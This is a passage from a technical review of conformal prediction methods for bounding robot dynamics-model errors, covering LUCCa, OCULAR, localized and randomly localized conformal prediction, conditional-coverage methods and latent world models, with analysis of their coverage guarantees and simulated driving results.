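This gives exactly the conformal region, because multiplying Σ by ξ divides r² by ξ, and r²/ξ ≤ χ² is equivalent to r ≤ q. In a leaf where q is 2.79, the covariance does not change. In a leaf where q is 7.75, LUCCa multiplies the covariance by 7.7, and each axis of the ellipsoid becomes 2.8 times as long.

The formula printed for OCULAR is q/χ², with q not squared, although its score is also the Mahalanobis distance. This is correct only for a squared distance. With an unsquared distance, it would shrink the covariance to 36% of its size even where the model is perfect, and coverage there would fall to about 41%. OCULAR's measured coverage on ordinary floor is above 90%, so the experiments cannot have used the printed formula with an unsquared score. *Lies We Can Trust* (Marques, Ghaffari and Berenson, 2025) pairs the unsquared distance with q², as LUCCa does.

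### Driving with LUCCa

Marques and Berenson first checked coverage from two starting states in a simulated corridor, one on ordinary floor and one on a slippery patch. They accelerated and braked the robot and compared 2,500 simulated outcomes with the predicted regions. In every case, LUCCa's region for the first step contained at least 90% of the outcomes. The model's uncalibrated region contained about 90% on ordinary floor but far less on the slippery patch.

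The driving tests use the bound inside a planner instead of a separate safety filter. In each cycle, the planner samples 4,096 possible sequences of eight actions and weighs them by cost. The cost rises with the distance to the goal and the predicted uncertainty, and it includes a large penalty if an ellipsoid touches a known obstacle. The planner can therefore respond to a larger bound by keeping further from obstacles or slowing down, which reduces the model's error on a patch.

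The robot drove 30 times on each of four maps. With LUCCa it collided once in 120 runs, on the map with an L-shaped turn. With the uncalibrated model it collided in 30% of the runs in the corridor, 80% on the L-shaped turn and 83% in a narrow passage, and it also collided often on a U-shaped turn. When the uncalibrated robot reached the goal, it was sometimes much quicker, averaging 367 steps in the narrow passage compared with 505 for LUCCa.

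These results show that accounting for model error helps the planner, but not that the error bound needs to vary by region, because the test compared LUCCa only with the uncalibrated model. A single conformal bound might have prevented many of the same collisions. It is also hard to say why LUCCa helped, because its ellipsoids both trigger the cost function's collision penalty and discourage the robot from entering uncertain states.

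Using LUCCa while driving added about 0.3 ms to each planning cycle, because the planner only has to look up a leaf and multiply a matrix. Collecting the calibration data is the greater practical difficulty. The tree takes the robot's position on the map as one of its inputs, so its leaves correspond to particular places, and a robot that moves to another building needs new data from there. Similarly, a car would have to drive over a whole road before it could use this method to find the icy parts.

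### Recognising the floor by camera

OCULAR replaces the tree's position input with what the robot sees. The robot has a depth camera and software that labels each pixel with a class, such as a type of floor or an obstacle. OCULAR uses the depths to project these labels onto a small top-down map of the ground ahead. It marks the visible edge of an obstacle as occupied and everything behind it as unknown.

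This plan still has too many pixels for a tree, so OCULAR compresses it with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reduce an image to a few numbers and reconstruct the image from them. OCULAR keeps only the half that reduces the image, which turns each plan into six numbers. The tree then splits on velocity, action and these six numbers. Icy patches at opposite ends of a hall, or in different halls, can now share a leaf if they look alike to the robot.

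The autoencoder and the tree learn only from the first set of transitions, so both are fixed before calibration begins, and the ranking argument again holds within each leaf. The argument still requires the transitions on the new map to be exchangeable with the calibration data, which nobody can check before driving there. Marques and Berenson assume that the robot behaves the same way on similar floor on every map, so ice is always equally slippery. This holds in their simulations because the factor is always 1.3 and the pixel labels are always correct. If black ice were mislabeled as wet asphalt, the robot would use the wrong leaf's error bound, and that leaf's guarantee would not cover the mistake.

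The autoencoder also learns to reproduce the plan, not to predict the model's error, so its six numbers could omit a feature that matters greatly for grip but occupies few pixels. Marques and Berenson acknowledge this and report that some settings of the autoencoder and the tree produce poor partitions that can lead to undercoverage. The guarantee for each leaf can still hold when this happens. If a leaf mixes ordinary and slippery floor, its bound can hold for 90% of the mixture and still fail in most of the slippery cases.

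### How far the global bound falls short

Marques and Berenson compared the methods on four flat maps, named S, L, H and U after their shapes. The global bound and LUCCa used calibration data from the map they were tested on, between 71,000 and 147,000 transitions. OCULAR used only data from the other three maps, between 176,000 and 242,000 transitions. For each test state and action, the simulator generated 10,000 possible next states, and the target was for 90% of them to fall inside the bound.

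| Map | Global bound, ordinary floor | Global bound, slippery floor | LUCCa, slippery floor | OCULAR, slippery floor | Implied share of slippery cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 100.0% | 69.7% | 93.4% | 93.4% | 33% |
| L | 100.0% | 69.1% | 93.8% | 93.7% | 32% |
| H | 100.0% | 61.8% | 93.9% | 91.0% | 26% |
| U | 100.0% | 71.6% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 35% |

On ordinary floor, LUCCa and OCULAR had coverage between 90.5% and 91.4%. The model's own uncalibrated region covered about 90% there but only 6.4% on slippery floor. A global bound is much better than no calibration, but on slippery floor it still missed about three or four times as often as the target allows.

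The last column is calculated from the miss rates, not measured. If the global bound misses 10% of all cases and none on ordinary floor, the share of cases on slippery floor, p, times the miss rate there must equal 10%. On map S that miss rate is 30.3%, so p is 0.10/0.303, or about a third. This assumes that the bound covered 90% of the test cases, which may not hold exactly because the test speeds differed somewhat from the calibration speeds. Nearly all the permitted misses fell on slippery floor, so the miss rate there was close to the maximum that marginal coverage allows, which is α divided by the region's share.

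Marques and Berenson also compared the volume of each bound with that of an ideal one, the smallest rescaling of the model's ellipsoid that covers 90% of outcomes in the given state. Finding the ideal bound requires the true dynamics, so no real method could use it. The global bound was too large on ordinary floor, with a median volume 40 to 53 times the ideal, and too small on slippery floor, at 0.67 to 0.89 times the ideal. LUCCa and OCULAR stayed between 1.00 and 1.15 times the ideal on both.

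The factor of 50 is a ratio of volumes in four dimensions, so each axis of the global ellipsoid was about 2.7 times as long as necessary on ordinary floor. On slippery floor, each axis was typically 3 to 10% too short. The median ratio there was below 1, so the global bound was too small in more than half of the slippery test states.

OCULAR matched LUCCa without any data from the test map. Results were similar when Marques and Berenson ran OCULAR with data from the test map only. When they removed the camera and let the tree split on velocity and action alone, coverage on slippery floor was between 88.9% and 90.7%, but the median volume on ordinary floor rose to about 60 times the ideal. The volume rose because this version uses the same bound on both kinds of floor for a given velocity and action.

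### When a bound is too wide to plan with

OCULAR's driving tests include a global bound, which LUCCa's did not. Each method had 30 runs per map, and a run counted as a success if the robot reached every subgoal without a collision.

| Method | Successful runs on the four flat maps | Successful runs on the three camera maps |
|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated model | 12 of 120 | 0 of 90 |
| Global bound | 0 of 120 | 0 of 90 |
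| Calibrated by velocity and action, no camera | 120 of 120 | 60 of 90 |
| LUCCa | 120 of 120 | 90 of 90 |
| OCULAR | 120 of 120 | 90 of 90 |

On the flat maps, the global bound did worse than no calibration at all. It was so wide that every sampled plan appeared to hit something, so all plans received the same collision penalty. The penalty therefore had no effect on which plan was chosen, and the robot drove straight for the goal and into obstacles. A safety filter that treated the bound as a strict limit would have rejected every plan and fallen back on a safe action. The robot would probably have stopped instead of crashing, but it still would not have reached the goal.

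The planner makes the problem much worse by taking the enlarged ellipsoid from one step as the starting uncertainty for the next and then enlarging the result again. With the global bound, this stretches the initial uncertainty by a factor of about 2.7 per step, or several thousand (2.7⁹) over the planner's nine steps. On ordinary floor, LUCCa and OCULAR hardly enlarge the ellipsoid, so their uncertainty stays manageable. The global bound therefore fails in these tests both because it is wide at each step and because the planner applies it repeatedly.

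The version without a camera completed all 120 runs on the flat maps, although its median bound on ordinary floor was even wider than the global one. Its bounds shrink when the robot slows down, so the planner could always find slow plans that appeared safe. It needed only 2 to 7% more steps than OCULAR. On these maps, a bound that varied with speed was enough to avoid collisions, and recognising the floor mainly saved time.

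The camera mattered more in Isaac Sim, a simulator that produces realistic images. Marques and Berenson used three versions of a snow-covered road junction, with time steps of 0.2 s. Without the camera, coverage on the snow fell to between 76% and 82%, and the robot collided in all 30 runs on one version. With OCULAR, coverage on the snow was 90.1% to 91.0%, and the robot completed every run.

On the same map, the global bound covered 99.8% of the test outcomes on ordinary floor and 93.0% on the snow, both above the target. The robot still collided in all 30 runs, because it picked up too much speed on the snow. The coverage test used a narrower range of speeds than the calibration data, so the 93.0% figure probably leaves out the fastest states. Measured coverage can meet the target on each kind of floor and still be too low at the speeds where collisions happen.

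Thirty successful runs on a map rule out, with 95% confidence, only collision rates above about 10%. This is enough to show that OCULAR outperforms a global bound that never succeeded, but not that either regional method would be safe in everyday use.

### Data from a grid

To collect these transitions, Marques and Berenson placed the robot at evenly spaced positions, gave it every combination of evenly spaced velocities and accelerations, and simulated one step from each. This produces plenty of fast transitions on slippery floor, which a robot would rarely record while driving carefully.

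The gap between the global and regional bounds therefore depends on the grid. The slippery share of a quarter to a third mainly reflects how much of each map is slippery, not how often a robot would drive there. If a robot spent only 5% of its steps on slippery floor and the global bound missed all of them, the bound would reach a 10% miss rate overall by missing about 5% of the ordinary steps. Its axes would then be at most 10% longer than those of the uncalibrated bound, which covers only 6.4% on slippery floor. The global bound would thus be much worse on the slippery patches for a robot that visits them less often, while a regional bound would keep its guarantee.

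The tests also cover only 11 to 26 positions per map. Each map has between 2,816 and 6,656 test cases, but every position accounts for 256 of them, one for each combination of velocity and acceleration. OCULAR depends on what the robot sees from a position, so the evidence that it succeeds on new maps comes from fairly few places.

A real robot records its data along a path, so successive transitions are not exchangeable. In a hardware experiment, Marques and colleagues drove a small wheeled robot with randomly chosen actions at roughly 0.1 to 0.3 m/s. They shuffled the recorded transitions before setting aside 237 for calibration and 4,511 for testing. LUCCa's ellipsoid with one global scale covered 91.8% of the test transitions, and a curved region that accounts for the robot's heading covered 90.4%, which shows that the scaling works with real measurements. Marques and colleagues report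 only overall coverage for this robot, so we cannot tell where the misses occurred. Shuffling also makes the calibration and test sets alike, but data from a later drive with a different controller may differ from both.

### Inside a leaf, and next to a wall

The regions in these experiments are based on the model's error, not on distance to an obstacle. This is the right choice for calibration as long as the tree finds every area where errors differ. The error in the simulations depends on the floor, speed and acceleration, but not on distance to a wall. The tests therefore cannot show whether a tree would find areas where a nearby obstacle causes the error, such as disturbed air beside a wall or glass that produces faulty LiDAR readings.

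A small area might not get its own leaf. In the flat-map tests, every leaf had to contain at least 300 of the transitions used to grow the tree. OCULAR used about 160,000 such transitions on maps S and H, so an area with less than about 0.2% of them had to share a leaf with other states, and the leaf's guarantee would not apply to that area on its own.

The minimum leaf size keeps the bounds fairly stable. OCULAR used 70% of its transitions to build the tree and 30% for calibration, so a leaf with 300 tree-building transitions has about 129 calibration transitions on average. The tree can have at most about 530 leaves of this size. If it had that many and their cases were independent, we would expect coverage below 85% in about 20 of them.

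The coverage reported for slippery floor is an average over speeds. The test velocities along each axis were ±0.6 and ±1.8 m/s, so a quarter of the slippery test cases had the top speed along both axes. OCULAR missed between 6.2% and 9.0% of outcomes on slippery floor. If all these misses came from the fastest quarter, the miss rate there would be between 25% and 36%. The true rate is probably much lower because the tree can split on velocity, but the averages do not rule out a rate this high. A table of coverage by both floor and speed would show the actual rate.

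Marques and Berenson also discarded every transition in which the robot hit an obstacle, from both the calibration data and the test cases. On slippery floor, these are mostly steps in which the robot was close to a wall and moving towards it. In this simulation, the errors on these steps would have been no different from those in the middle of a patch, so discarding them had little effect. On a real robot whose errors grow near walls, the same rule would remove the cases most needed to calibrate the bound.

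### A guarantee for one step

The conformal guarantee covers only one step, which is 0.05 s on the flat maps. Later steps start from a predicted state instead of a measured one, so their predictions are no longer exchangeable with the calibration data. OCULAR also needs to know what the camera will show from positions the robot has not yet reached, and it fills this in from the map built so far. Marques and Berenson make no theoretical claim about plans longer than one step.

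Marques and Berenson prove that LUCCa's guarantee extends to each later step of a plan if the approximate model is linear with normal noise and the controller corrects the whole deviation from the planned state at every step. Under these conditions, the error in each step arises in the same way as the error in the first. Correcting the whole deviation requires at least as many independent controls as state coordinates. Their proof uses one global scale, and they leave a version with regional bounds to future work.

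The robot in the experiments does not meet these conditions because it has two controls and four state coordinates. An acceleration can correct the robot's velocity within a step but cannot independently correct its position. In the corridor test, LUCCa's regions still contained at least 90% of the outcomes at all eight steps. Repeated enlargement made the later regions larger than necessary, which helps coverage but can make safe plans look impossible.

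At 1 m/s along one axis, the robot needs about 1.1 s, or 22 steps, to stop on ordinary floor. The error bound is guaranteed for only one step, and OCULAR's planner looked nine steps ahead. A bound on the next state alone cannot show whether the robot has already crossed the safety boundary. To show that, the bound would have to hold until the robot stops.

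## A braking car: error bounds weighted towards similar states

A tree's bounds can jump at the border between two leaves. Other methods avoid these borders by calculating a bound for each new state, giving the most weight to calibration errors from similar states, or by fitting a bound that varies with the state. The comparisons described below used simulated data, crime statistics, microscope images and data on abalones, but no robots. The proofs apply to any data drawn independently from one distribution, including data from a robot. The figures for the braking car were calculated rather than measured in tests.

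In the car's log of 1,000 calibration steps, 40 are fast and near a wall. To compare speeds, suppose that the car is near a wall in 200 steps, with speeds spread evenly from standstill to a top speed of 1.5 m/s. The 40 dangerous steps are then the fastest fifth of these, above 1.2 m/s. The errors have a standard deviation of 46 cm in those 40 steps and 10 cm in all the others, including the 800 in the open. Unless stated otherwise, the bounds below ignore the chance variation of small samples.

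### Weighting errors by similarity

Guan (2021), in *Localized Conformal Prediction*, weights each calibration error by how close its state is to the new one. A kernel H measures this closeness. It is a function of two states that is large when they are similar and small or zero when they are not. For a new state x, calibration case i has the weight

w_i = H(X_i, x) / (H(X_1, x) + … + H(X_n, x) + H(x, x)).

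The bound is the smallest q for which the calibration cases with scores up to q make up at least 1−α of the total weight. The new case also has a weight, H(x, x) divided by the same sum, and the method treats its error as infinite because it is still unknown. If H is constant, all weights are equal and the result is the ordinary split conformal bound.

The simplest kernel is a box, which is 1 if two states are within a distance h of each other and 0 otherwise. For the car, let it be 1 if both states are near a wall, or both are in the open, and their speeds differ by at most h. The method then amounts to split conformal prediction on the cases inside a window around the current speed. Near the wall, it gives these bounds:

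| Half-width h | Cases in the window at 1.1 m/s | Bound at 0.5 m/s | Bound at 1.1 m/s | Bound at 1.4 m/s | Miss rate at 1.4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 27 | 16 cm | 16 cm | 76 cm | 10% |
| 0.3 m/s | 80 | 16 cm | 48 cm | 69 cm | 13% |
| 1.5 m/s | 200 | 32 cm | 32 cm | 32 cm | 49% |

With h = 0.1, the bound is right at all three speeds. With h = 0.3, the window at 1.1 m/s reaches up to 1.4 m/s, so a third of its cases have the large errors and the bound is three times as wide as necessary. At 1.4 m/s, a quarter of the window's cases have the small errors, and the bound is slightly too narrow. The bound fails most often, in 20% of steps, just above 1.2 m/s, where half the window is on the safe side. With h = 1.5, every near-wall step has the same bound, which fails in about half of the dangerous steps.

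A narrow window holds few cases, which can make the bound larger or even infinite. With 27 cases, the bound is the second-largest error in the window, which at 1.4 m/s is typically about 86 cm instead of 76. If h is only 0.05, the window holds 13 cases on average, and in about 9% of logs it holds fewer than the nine needed for a finite 90% bound. At the top speed of 1.5 m/s there are no faster cases, so the window is half empty and the bound is infinite in about three-quarters of logs. For any kernel, the bound is infinite when the new case's own weight exceeds α. An infinite bound near the wall correctly indicates that the log has too few similar cases, but a filter that received one would have to stop the car.

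### Why the weighted quantile needs correcting

This procedure does not guarantee 90% coverage, even on average. The ranking argument behind conformal prediction requires the new case to be interchangeable with the calibration cases, but here the window is always centred on the new case. *Conformal prediction with local weights* (Hore and Barber, 2024) explains that, with probability 1−α, the weighted quantile would bound the error at another state drawn at random from the neighbourhood of x, but the error at x itself can be quite different.

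Coverage can fall far below the 90% target, as an invented example shows. Suppose the car spends 20% of its steps cruising and 1% in each of 80 different manoeuvres. Under the kernel, every manoeuvre is similar to cruising but not to any other manoeuvre, and all manoeuvre errors are larger than all cruising errors. In the window around a manoeuvre, 20 of every 21 cases are cruising steps. The 90% quantile is therefore a cruising error, and the bound fails in every manoeuvre. It holds in every cruising step, so overall coverage is 20%. Guan proved that the coverage of this uncorrected method can be arbitrarily low or arbitrarily high.

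Guan's remedy is to change the level of the quantile:

1. Assume a candidate outcome y for the new case, which gives n+1 complete cases.
2. For a trial level, compute the weighted quantile around each of the n+1 states in turn, and count the cases whose score does not exceed their own quantile.
3. Find the lowest level at which this count reaches (1−α)(n+1).
4. Include y in the prediction set if its score is no larger than the quantile around the new state at this level.

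The new case now goes through the same calculation as every other case, so it is equally likely to be any of the n+1 cases. At least a fraction 1−α of those cases are covered, which restores marginal coverage. Trying every possible outcome would be slow, but Guan gives an algorithm that avoids it.

In the cruising example, the corrected level is 99.4%, which gives coverage of 87.5% in the manoeuvres and 100% in cruising, or 90% on average. But the cruising bound becomes as wide as one of the largest manoeuvre errors. The correction fixes the average but does not ensure even coverage. Guan proves a result for individual states by also assuming that errors change smoothly, but Hore and Barber know of no local guarantee for the method without such an assumption.

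The braking car needs hardly any correction. With h = 0.3, the uncorrected bound is too wide just below 1.2 m/s and too narrow just above it, and overall it misses in about 9% of near-wall steps. The corrected bounds and their miss rates are nearly the same as those in the table, including the 20% miss rate just above 1.2 m/s.

### Drawing the centre at random

Hore and Barber get a local guarantee by moving the centre of the window. Their method, randomly localized conformal prediction, has three steps:

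1. Draw a random point x̃ from the kernel centred on the current state x. With a box kernel, every point within h of x is equally likely.
2. Weight all cases, including the new one, by their closeness to x̃ instead of x.
3. Take the weighted quantile as before, again treating the new case's error as infinite.

With a box kernel, if we know x̃ but not x, the current state is a random state from the window around x̃, just like the calibration cases in that window. The ranking argument therefore applies inside the window. The window acts like a region in a partition, except that the method draws a new one for each prediction. Coverage is at least 1−α given any x̃, and therefore also on average. For other kernels, the new state is more likely to be close to x̃ than a calibration state is, and the weights correct for this.

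The local guarantee applies to every set B of states, without anyone having to name B in advance. With a box kernel, it is

coverage in B ≥ 1 − α − (share of B's states that lie within 2h of its edge).

For a kernel with tails, such as the Gaussian, the shortfall also includes a term for the chance that x̃ lands far from x.

For the car, let B be the fast near-wall states. Only their edge at 1.2 m/s matters, because the kernel never mixes near-wall steps with open ones. With h = 0.1, two-thirds of these states are within 0.2 m/s of the edge, so the guaranteed coverage is only 23%. The actual coverage would be about 87%, because the windows only partly mix large and small errors. Raising the guarantee to 80% requires h = 0.015, which leaves only four cases from the log in a typical window. Getting 50 cases there would take about 12,500 calibration steps. If the designer knows that 1.2 m/s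 is the critical speed, a fixed region guarantees 90% coverage from the existing 40 cases, so the random window is useful mainly when nobody knows where the errors change.

The drawback is that the same state can have a different bound each time. With h = 0.3, the car's bound is always 16 cm at 0.5 m/s, but it varies between 16 and 69 cm at 1.1 m/s and between 48 and 76 cm at 1.4 m/s. In Hore and Barber's own simulations, the width varied by around 20–25% of its average in the worst case.

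This is a particular problem for a safety filter, which checks actions many times a second. If the filter draws a new centre in every cycle and rejects a move towards the wall, the task controller can propose the same move again until a draw produces a bound narrow enough to allow it. The guarantee covers one prediction with one random draw, not the most favourable of many. Hore and Barber tried to remove the randomness by averaging over many draws. This lowers the guaranteed coverage from 1−α to 1−2α, which is 80% in this example, although in practice the averaged bounds were often far too wide. They leave finding a better solution as an open problem.

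### Groups that overlap

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, do not weight neighbours. They start from a list of ways in which misses should balance out. Let f be a function of the state, and let the indicator 1{covered} be 1 if the bound contains the true error and 0 otherwise. State-conditional coverage of exactly 1−α is equivalent to

E[ f(X) · (1{covered} − (1−α)) ] = 0 for every function f.

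This is impossible to guarantee for all functions, so Gibbs and his co-authors require it only for a chosen class. If the class contains only constants, the condition is marginal coverage. If it contains a function that is 1 for fast states and 0 otherwise, the fast states as a group must have 90% coverage. Groups may overlap, unlike those in a partition.

The bound comes from quantile regression, which fits a function g(x) to the scores. An error s above g costs (1−α)(s−g), and an error below it costs α(g−s). With α = 0.1, each centimetre by which an error exceeds the bound costs nine times as much as a centimetre of unused width. At the minimum, raising g slightly in proportion to any f in the class must neither increase nor reduce the total cost. Apart from cases that lie exactly on the fitted curve, this happens only if

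sum over all cases of f(X_i) · (1{covered}_i − (1−α)) = 0,

which is the required balance, measured on the data. Duchi's fitted threshold uses the same kind of regression on the calibration cases alone. Gibbs and colleagues add the new case with a candidate score, so that the regression treats it like the others and the balance carries over to it. They fit the regression once and then update it for each new state, which is much faster than refitting it for every candidate.

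For the car, the natural class contains a constant, an indicator for "fast" (above 1.2 m/s) and one for "near a wall". The bound is then a base value plus one amount if the car is fast and another if it is near a wall. If 200 of the 800 open steps are fast, the regression gives these results:

| Kind of step | Steps | Bound | Miss rate | Bound with a third indicator, "fast and near a wall" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
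| Slow, in the open | 600 | 15 cm | 12% | 16 cm |
| Fast, in the open | 200 | 22 cm | 3% | 16 cm |
| Slow, near a wall | 160 | 27 cm | 1% | 16 cm |
| Fast, near a wall | 40 | 33 cm | 47% | 76 cm |

Using separate indicators for fast steps and near-wall steps does not ensure 90% coverage when both conditions hold. Coverage is 90% over all steps, over the fast steps and over the near-wall steps, but the bound fails in almost half of the steps that are both fast and near a wall. The other fast steps and the other near-wall steps have few misses, which keeps the averages at 90%. Near the wall, the bound is 27 cm at 0.5 and 1.1 m/s, which is wider than necessary, but at 1.4 m/s it is less than half the 76 cm needed.

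Adding an indicator for the combination solves the problem, but the four functions then separate all four kinds of step, so the bounds are the same as for a partition. Overlapping groups save data only if the designer leaves some combinations out. For example, ten yes-or-no properties of a state define 1,024 cells, but a constant, an indicator for each property and an indicator for each pair come to 56 functions. The guarantee then covers every pair of properties but not combinations of three or more.

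For any distribution, coverage in each listed group G is at least 1−α. If the errors are continuous, it exceeds 1−α by at most

(number of functions) / ((n+1) · P(X in G)).

With four functions and 1,000 cases, this is about 10 percentage points for the 40 dangerous steps, so the bound there could be much too wide. A randomised version gives exactly 90%. Both figures are averages over possible calibration sets.

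The same equation also covers some changes in how the car drives. When f is never negative, coverage would still be 90% if the car visited each state in proportion to f(x) times its frequency in the log. With the third indicator, the bound therefore remains valid if the car makes fast near-wall steps three times as often, as long as the mix of states within those steps stays the same. If they were all at 1.5 m/s, the guarantee would no longer apply. The 76 cm bound would still hold 90% of the time in this example, but only because the errors are equally large at every speed above 1.2 m/s.

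### When the method can estimate its own shortfall

Indicators require the designer to choose thresholds such as 1.2 m/s. To avoid this, Gibbs and colleagues also use a class of smooth functions built from kernel bumps, each centred on one state. Such a class is flexible enough to fit every score exactly, in which case every candidate outcome passes and the bound is infinite. They therefore add a penalty λ‖g‖² that keeps the fitted curve smooth. This makes the bound finite but gives up exact coverage in each neighbourhood. Apart from a small error, coverage under a bump f becomes

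1 − α − 2λ⟨g, f⟩ / E[f(X)],

where ⟨g, f⟩ measures how closely the penalised part of the fitted curve lines up with the bump. All of these terms can be estimated from the calibration data, so the designer can estimate how far coverage near a particular state is from the target.

Gibbs and colleagues compared this method with Guan's on Communities and Crime, a public data set for predicting a community's rate of violent crime from figures such as income, age and unemployment. They split the data 200 times into 650 communities for training, 650 for calibration and 694 for testing, and used the same Gaussian kernel for both methods. Both methods had 90% coverage overall. Gibbs and colleagues then measured coverage among communities similar to each of two particular ones, by weighting the test cases with the kernel. This local coverage deviated noticeably from 90%, by similar amounts for both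 methods. Gibbs and colleagues' estimates closely matched the deviations of their own method, whereas Guan's method gives no such estimate.

These neighbourhoods were broad. In a closely related analysis, Gibbs and colleagues calculated that the weighted test cases around the same two communities carried as much information as about 275 equally weighted cases, or 40% of the test set. Localized prediction can therefore miss its target even over large parts of the data. The braking car's dangerous states make up only 4% of its log, and its errors change abruptly at the edge of those states.

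A second experiment suggests what to do when the designer knows which groups matter but cannot tell which group a new case belongs to. The task was to identify, from a microscope image, which of 1,339 genetic treatments a cell had received. The images came from different experiments, and prediction quality varied between them. Gibbs and colleagues trained a model to predict which experiment an image came from and used its predicted probabilities as the functions f. Coverage was close to the target in every experiment and cell type, whereas a single threshold gave very uneven coverage. A car could use the predicted probability that the floor is wet in the same way. The guarantee would apply to states weighted by that probability, not to wet floor itself, so it would help little on a wet patch that the model predicts is dry.

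### Similarity in many dimensions

A kernel on speed alone leaves out the car's heading, its distance from the wall and the state of the floor. Adding them makes the neighbours more similar but much rarer. Suppose that 1,000 calibration cases are spread evenly over every coordinate and that the window covers a fifth of each coordinate's range. The window contains 200 cases with one coordinate, 40 with two and 8 with three, which is already too few for a finite 90% bound. To keep 50 cases, the window would have to cover 61% of each range with six coordinates and 86% with twenty, which is too wide to select only similar states.

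For kernels without a sharp edge, the corresponding count is the effective sample size, (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i². It equals k if k cases share the weight equally, and it is close to 1 if one case has almost all the weight. Hore and Barber use an averaged version of this formula to choose the kernel width. They estimate it on data not used for calibration, so that the choice does not depend on the calibration errors.

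They compared the methods on simulated data with up to 50 dimensions and 2,000 calibration cases, where the errors generally grow with distance from the centre. They measured coverage separately for the inner and outer halves of the states. With a fixed kernel width, the random centre gave almost equal coverage in both halves except in the lowest dimensions, while Guan's method gave severely uneven coverage. In 50 dimensions, however, the new case typically has more than 80% of the total weight at this width, so an ordinary bound would be infinite, and equal coverage does not mean that the bounds are usable.

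In their second, more informative comparison, Hore and Barber widened the kernels to keep the effective sample size at 50. Except in the lowest dimensions, coverage in each half of the states was about one percentage point from the target with the random centre and about three points with Guan's method. Both deviations are small, but these are averages over large groups, and coverage in a region with 4% of the states could be much further from the target without changing them much.

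They also predicted the ages of abalones from their sex and four body measurements, with about 1,400 calibration cases. The uncorrected weighted quantile gave too little coverage with narrow kernels and too much with wide ones. Guan's correction gave the right overall coverage, but with the narrowest kernel, coverage was clearly too high at some shell lengths and too low at others. With the random centre, coverage stayed close to 90% across shell lengths.

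Another way to deal with many dimensions is to learn which differences between states matter. Feng, Reich and colleagues (2026), in *DANCE*, do this for image classification. An existing neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, and a second model learns a matrix M that stretches the directions that help to predict the label and shrinks the others. The distance between two images z and z′ is then

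√((z−z′) M (z−z′)ᵀ).

The score of a calibration image is the number of nearest neighbours the method must examine before the correct label appears. Split conformal prediction uses these scores to set a cutoff q, and the prediction set contains every label among the new image's q nearest neighbours. With 1,000 calibration images, coverage exceeds the target by at most 0.1 percentage points if no scores are tied and the cutoff lies within the range searched. Feng and colleagues keep only the labels that also appear in a second set, which is based on how densely the neighbours lie. If each set has 95% coverage, the resulting set has at least 90%.

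This method uses similarity in the score, not in the calibration weights, so the calibration is ordinary split conformal prediction and needs no correction or random centre. The guarantee is still only marginal, and the method needs separate data for learning M, for the neighbours and for calibration. For the braking car, a learned distance could ignore heading and give more weight to differences in speed. This would leave more useful neighbours for each near-wall step, but the distance would have to be learned from the same scarce fast steps near the wall.

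## Control from camera images: learned error shapes and limits on where the robot may go

A robot using camera images has no ready list of coordinates, such as speed and distance to the wall, for finding similar calibration cases. Its designer can instead train a second model to predict how large the first model's errors will be in each state, then use the calibration data to scale those predictions by one common factor. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues do this for simulated robot arms in *Pixels to Proofs*. They also bar their planner from states unlike the calibration data.

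### Predicting in compressed images

The planner uses a latent world model, which predicts the future in a compressed description of the camera image instead of in physical coordinates. An encoder turns each image of 224 by 224 pixels into a short list of numbers z, with between 5 and 48 entries depending on the task. The state s consists of z and its recent changes, which carry information about motion. A second network f predicts the next state from the current state and the action u. If s⁺ is the state that the encoder computes from the next images, the prediction error is

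e = s⁺ − f(s, u).

This error has no physical unit, so a bound on it doesn't give a clearance in centimetres. Nath and colleagues therefore use images that the simulator has labelled safe or unsafe to train a classifier that gives each z a safety score. The planner has to keep this score high enough for every latent state that the error bound allows.

### One scale for every ellipsoid

Half of the calibration transitions serve to learn the shape of the error. A network outputs a covariance matrix Σ(s,u) for each state and action, and training minimises the average of

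½ (eᵀΣ⁻¹e + log det Σ).

The first term penalises a covariance that is too small for the observed error, and the second penalises one that is unnecessarily large. On the other half of the transitions, Nath and colleagues compute the score eᵀΣ⁻¹e, the square of the distance that LUCCa uses, and take its conformal quantile q. The error bound in any state is then the ellipsoid of all errors with

eᵀ Σ(s,u)⁻¹ e ≤ q.

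The ellipsoid can be wide in one state and narrow in another, but the scale q is the same everywhere, whereas LUCCa calculated a separate scale for each region. The coverage guarantee is therefore still marginal, meaning it holds on average over states.

Coverage would be the same in every state if Σ were correct up to a common factor and the errors, divided by their predicted spread, had the same distribution everywhere. *Multivariate Standardized Residuals for Conformal Prediction* (2025) characterises distributions for which this kind of score approaches state-conditional coverage as the amount of data grows. With a finite log and a learned Σ, the conformal guarantee doesn't bound how much coverage varies between states.

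Suppose the errors are one-dimensional and normal, and the learned standard deviation is right in most states but half the true value near obstacles. If states near obstacles are rare, a 90% bound extends about 1.645 learned standard deviations to either side. Near an obstacle, this is only 0.82 true standard deviations, and the error exceeds it 41% of the time. For the braking car, the few near-wall steps raise the common scale slightly. The bound is then 17 cm in ordinary steps and 39 cm in fast near-wall steps, where it fails 39% of the time. This is lower than the 70% failure rate of a single 18 cm bound, but about four times the intended 10%.

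Mistakes in the learned covariance affect coverage more when the state has more coordinates. The state in the simplest arm task has ten. If the state errors were normally distributed and the learned standard deviation were half the true one in every direction, a nominal 90% ellipsoid would miss about 95% of the time. Even a standard deviation only 10% too small would raise the miss rate to about 23%.

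The network that learns Σ also has the least data near obstacles. If it does not learn to distinguish the car's fast near-wall steps from the others, it predicts the same standard deviation for all steps, about 13 cm. Calibration then rescales this to the same 18 cm as before, and the near-wall miss rate is again 70%. Nath and colleagues chose a constant covariance in two of their three safety tests, so their bound in those tests is an ellipsoid of the same size and shape in every state.

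### From one step to a plan

System level synthesis turns the one-step ellipsoids into a tube around a plan of T steps. It optimises the planned path together with a feedback rule for correcting deviations, and calculates how an error in one step would affect later steps under that rule. Nath and colleagues divide the plan's tolerated miss rate δ equally among its T steps, as *Safe-Ballbot* does.

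The theorem assumes that the scores during planning are exchangeable with the calibration scores, and that the ellipsoids used in the plan contain the ellipsoids at the states the robot actually reaches. A constant covariance satisfies the second condition automatically. If the covariance varies, the robot may drift from the planned state to one with a larger ellipsoid. The planner doesn't check for this because it evaluates Σ along the planned path.

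The main text describes the calibration transitions as held out, but the appendix states that they come from the same expert runs used to train the models. Any overlap between the calibration and training data would tend to make the bound too narrow.

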